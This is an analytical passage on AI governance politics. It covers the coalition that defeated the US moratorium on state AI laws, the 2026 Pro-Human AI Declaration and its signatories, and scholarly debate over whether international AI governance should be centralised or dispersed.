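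Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws had different reasons. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children and would not meet again for two years. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) explains that Tennessee stood to lose the ability to enforce its laws on deepfakes and on AI in education. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene celebrated the vote as a victory for federalism. Cheddar emphasises that many Republicans had come to distrust the large technology companies. The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* reports that a lawyer for Trump asked Steve Bannon, the president's former strategist, for an hour of his talk show to attack the measure.

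Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had opposed it. They agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws on child safety online, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name or likeness without consent. This would have given child-safety campaigners and performers part of what they wanted, but very little to people worried about discrimination or catastrophic risk.

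Inside Privacy reports that the deal collapsed during the final votes and that Blackburn then helped sponsor the amendment to remove the moratorium. One problem was that an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics expected years of lawsuits over what that meant (Goodwin, 2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, quoted by IAPP, said the compromise did nothing for children or consumers. The coalition therefore stayed together when offered a compromise that many of its members considered worthless. It is unknown how child-safety groups would have responded to an exemption without that condition.

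The margin also exaggerates the agreement. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so nearly all its supporters must have given up on it by then. The opponents formed the broadest coalition on AI so far, but they only had to agree that states should keep their powers, which meant defending a fragmented system. Tennessee could go on protecting singers and Texas could go on protecting children without either state taking up the other's cause.

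Hardly any of the public arguments against the moratorium had concerned rogue AI or weapons, but people worried about catastrophic risk still benefited from its defeat. California enacted SB 53 less than three months later, and New York and Illinois followed with laws of their own. The moratorium could have made all three laws expensive to enforce. This outcome is close to what Stix and Maas had hoped for.

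Supporters tried again that November, this time through the annual defence bill. UnHerd (2025) describes opposition from progressive Democrats, conservative Republicans and populists. Congressional leaders dropped the proposal. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* links their decision to pressure from a similar coalition, including parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Trump had already drafted an executive order with the same aim, and this coalition had less influence over him than over Congress.

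### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 some of the same people tried to agree on what they wanted. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, organised a secret meeting of about 90 political, religious and community leaders in a New Orleans hotel. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), they did not know who else was coming until they entered the room.

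The institute announced the result on 4 March. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives 34. The principles fall under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and the accountability of companies.

| Part of the coalition | Some of the signatories |
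| --- | --- |
| Unions | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA |
| Faith groups | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
| Conservatives | Institute for Family Studies, Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck |
| Progressives | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen |
| AI safety | ControlAI, PauseAI, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
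| AI ethics and digital rights | Center for AI and Digital Policy, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation |

Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union helped with the drafting. According to AIChief, she found that her union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". A few months of conversation connected these two silos.

The organisations listed with Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) include no company that develops frontier models. The Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress are missing too, although both had opposed the moratorium. AI Now, Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Timnit Gebru's research institute are also absent. Some of these groups may have refused to sign, and others may never have been invited.

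The text may be part of the reason. None of the 33 principles mentions collective bargaining, the environment, or discrimination, which was the founding concern of AI ethics. Conservatives and progressives disagree about all three, so the drafters probably avoided them. An ethics researcher could reasonably see these omissions as the blurring of priorities that critics of joint agendas expect.

Some of the principles are specific enough to become laws. The signatories want off-switches for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. They also want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Other principles, such as the one that developers should create "authentic value", are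 too vague for a court to enforce.

Signing commits an organisation only to the "spirit" of the principles. Project Liberty Institute signed but added that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Liability is supposed to be one of the measures that unite these groups, yet this reservation came before any legislature had begun drafting the law.

A poll of 1,004 likely voters accompanied the announcement. Eighty per cent chose a description of AI that keeps people in charge, protects children and holds companies responsible, and 10% chose one with fast progress and few rules. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll to support its own declaration, and the first description combines several popular ideas without mentioning any drawbacks. Respondents were also asked about each principle separately, and most principles got between 69% and 85% support. These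 results show that voters like the principles, but not which ones they would give up to get the others.

There is little sign yet that the declaration has changed any law. Illinois enacted a frontier AI law four months later, but it built on laws in California and New York. So far the declaration has mostly produced publicity and organisation. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, and Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on a form for reporting harm from AI. By September, the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed the progressive campaign groups Ekō and UltraViolet among the leading supporters. Ekō is collecting signatures through *Pro Human Declaration* and hopes for a million before the organisers deliver the text to policymakers.

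The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a more permanent body, with more than 50 member organisations, a steering committee and its own chief executive. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute co-founded it. Its aims include coordinating policy at state, federal and international level.

A Florida bill shows what may happen when supporters of the declaration turn to legislation. It would stop children from opening accounts with chatbot companions without a parent's permission. Some of its opponents dislike age checks and digital identity cards, so two of the declaration's principles, child protection and privacy, conflict. Humans First, one of the signatories, supports the bill and sent people to demand a vote on it. But Spitfire News reports that at a public meeting in Manhattan, its organisers mentioned the bill only briefly and otherwise avoided the subject. Avoiding it may help keep a mixed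 audience together, but it does not help them settle the disagreement.

Labour groups also continue to pursue their own agenda. In a statement on AI published by the Economic Policy Institute, they urge Congress to act, focusing on employers who use automated systems in ways that harm workers.

Pope Leo XIV has also tried to treat the concerns as one, in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Catholic teaching. Its subtitle refers to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, a theme broad enough to include jobs, surveillance and loss of control. The letter is dated 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's best-known text on workers in the industrial age. A pope can reach people who would never read a think tank's report, but he has no power to make companies submit their models for testing.

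### One central institution or many

Somebody has to enforce any rules a coalition wins, and AI companies operate across borders. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to examine whether a single international body should govern AI. Kemp also worked on the Cambridge map of catastrophic risks, and Maas and Stix proposed incompletely theorized agreements.

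| Criterion | Arrangement it favours | Historical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political power | Central | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules |
| Efficiency and participation | Central | Hundreds of environmental agreements strain the budgets of small delegations |
| Speed and flexibility | Dispersed | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
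| Strict rules with wide membership | Dispersed | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Campaigners left a stalled forum and won a treaty banning landmines |
| Coordination | Depends on the design | Separate trade agreements took decades to come together in the WTO |

The WTO example gives mixed support for centralising power. Countries that joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade with those that stayed out, and Rhodes and Kemp consider these restrictions one of the main reasons for its success. The WTO did not exist then, and environmental negotiators have since become wary of measures that could conflict with its rules. A strong institution for AI might similarly discourage labour or human-rights bodies from making rules that could conflict with its own.

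Efficiency is a more straightforward argument for a common institution. Several forums may discuss AI in the same week, and each needs its own technical experts. Large companies can send somebody to all of them, but small countries and charities often cannot, so dispersed institutions may hear mostly from the industry they are supposed to oversee. A central body, however, lets lobbyists concentrate their efforts in one place.

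Central negotiations are slow, though trade talks also grew in size and scope as they got longer. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The later round took about eleven times as long, but it involved about 45 times as many pairs of countries (7,750, up from 171), and it also dealt with patents and created the WTO. The delay would still be a serious problem for AI, since a treaty that took seven and a half years to negotiate would describe systems that nobody used any more.

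Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give you what you want. It helped the campaign against landmines, but powerful states usually do it best. Rich countries moved the rules on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into trade talks, despite protests from poorer countries. In AI, leading companies joined the OECD's expert group while apparently giving less priority to similar work at the UN.

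Having several regulators instead of one is also better suited to finding dangers than to containing them. Suppose three countries test the same model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If one warning is enough to stop the release everywhere, the chance that the flaw gets through is 0.8% (0.2³), because all three countries have to miss it. If each country instead has to stop its own companies from releasing such a model, with the same 20% chance of failing, and one release anywhere is enough for a disaster, the chance of at least one failure is 49% (1 − 0.8³). Both figures assume that the countries make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they rely on the same test results from the developer.

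*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) puts more trust in dispersed institutions and cites Elinor Ostrom's research showing that many overlapping bodies can manage water and fisheries well. Each body can experiment, and others can copy what works. But a village that manages its fishery badly mostly harms itself and its neighbours, so Ostrom's findings are more relevant to AI in schools or hospitals than to a model that could help somebody start a pandemic.

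Cihon and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how a central body is designed, and that a bad design could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Their later article *Fragmentation and the Future* reaches the same conclusion after applying the criteria to high-level machine intelligence. In the meantime, they would monitor whether existing institutions contradict one another or manage to coordinate their work and fill gaps without a central authority.

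### Who would build it

Maas returned to the subject in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He observes that separate communities discuss civilian AI, military AI and the most advanced systems, and he tries to connect them. He is sceptical of banning particular AI techniques, because most have both harmless and harmful uses, and would focus on what systems can do. He thinks small, informal groups of like-minded participants can settle norms first, even if this fragments governance further. He provides tools for judging whether a set of institutions is effective, resilient and coherent, but deliberately offers no blueprint.

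In his review, Chesterman praises the attempt to connect these communities but objects that Maas does not explain who would do the building. He counted more than 400 uses of "we" in the book and no mention of an architect. Governments and companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common purpose. Chesterman saw this problem himself as principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. When governments met in 2024 to discuss the body's proposals, he writes, they did not want an ambitious institution and had no money for one. The UN estimated that year that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred belonged to none.

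Chesterman's criticism weakens any proposal that treats design as the main obstacle, but it does not refute Maas, who set out to compare designs, not to predict what governments would accept. Chesterman thinks major international institutions usually need a crisis, as the UN needed the Second World War, though he accepts that governments acted quickly on the ozone layer.

Governments still have some power over the companies. American export controls limit who can buy the most advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted the export of some models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, but the next administration declined to enforce the rule. An international body that relied on one government's controls could lose them after an election.

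A single body would also have to deal with rivalry between states. Guey and colleagues analyse China's proposed AI organisation using the idea of "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied countries build new institutions to challenge the rules of existing ones. Max argues that military AI does not form a regime complex, because NATO and China pursue opposed goals rather than manage a shared problem. This seems too pessimistic, since the United States and the Soviet Union were also opponents when they signed their missile treaties, although those treaties dealt with weapons that both sides could count.

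Chesterman would ask much less of international rules. He thinks they mainly lack red lines against AI that people could not control or contain, and minimum transparency requirements so that somebody can always trace a system's actions to a person, company or state. He thinks existing human-rights and product-liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety if governments make it apply. Many ethics researchers would doubt that, and the lawsuit over Meta's layoffs shows how hard it can be to apply old law to an automated ranking.

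His narrower list would nevertheless be easier to negotiate than a treaty on everything people fear about AI. The signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration already support one such red line, the prohibition on superintelligence. But most of the leading signatories are American, and they would need allies in Beijing as well as in Congress.
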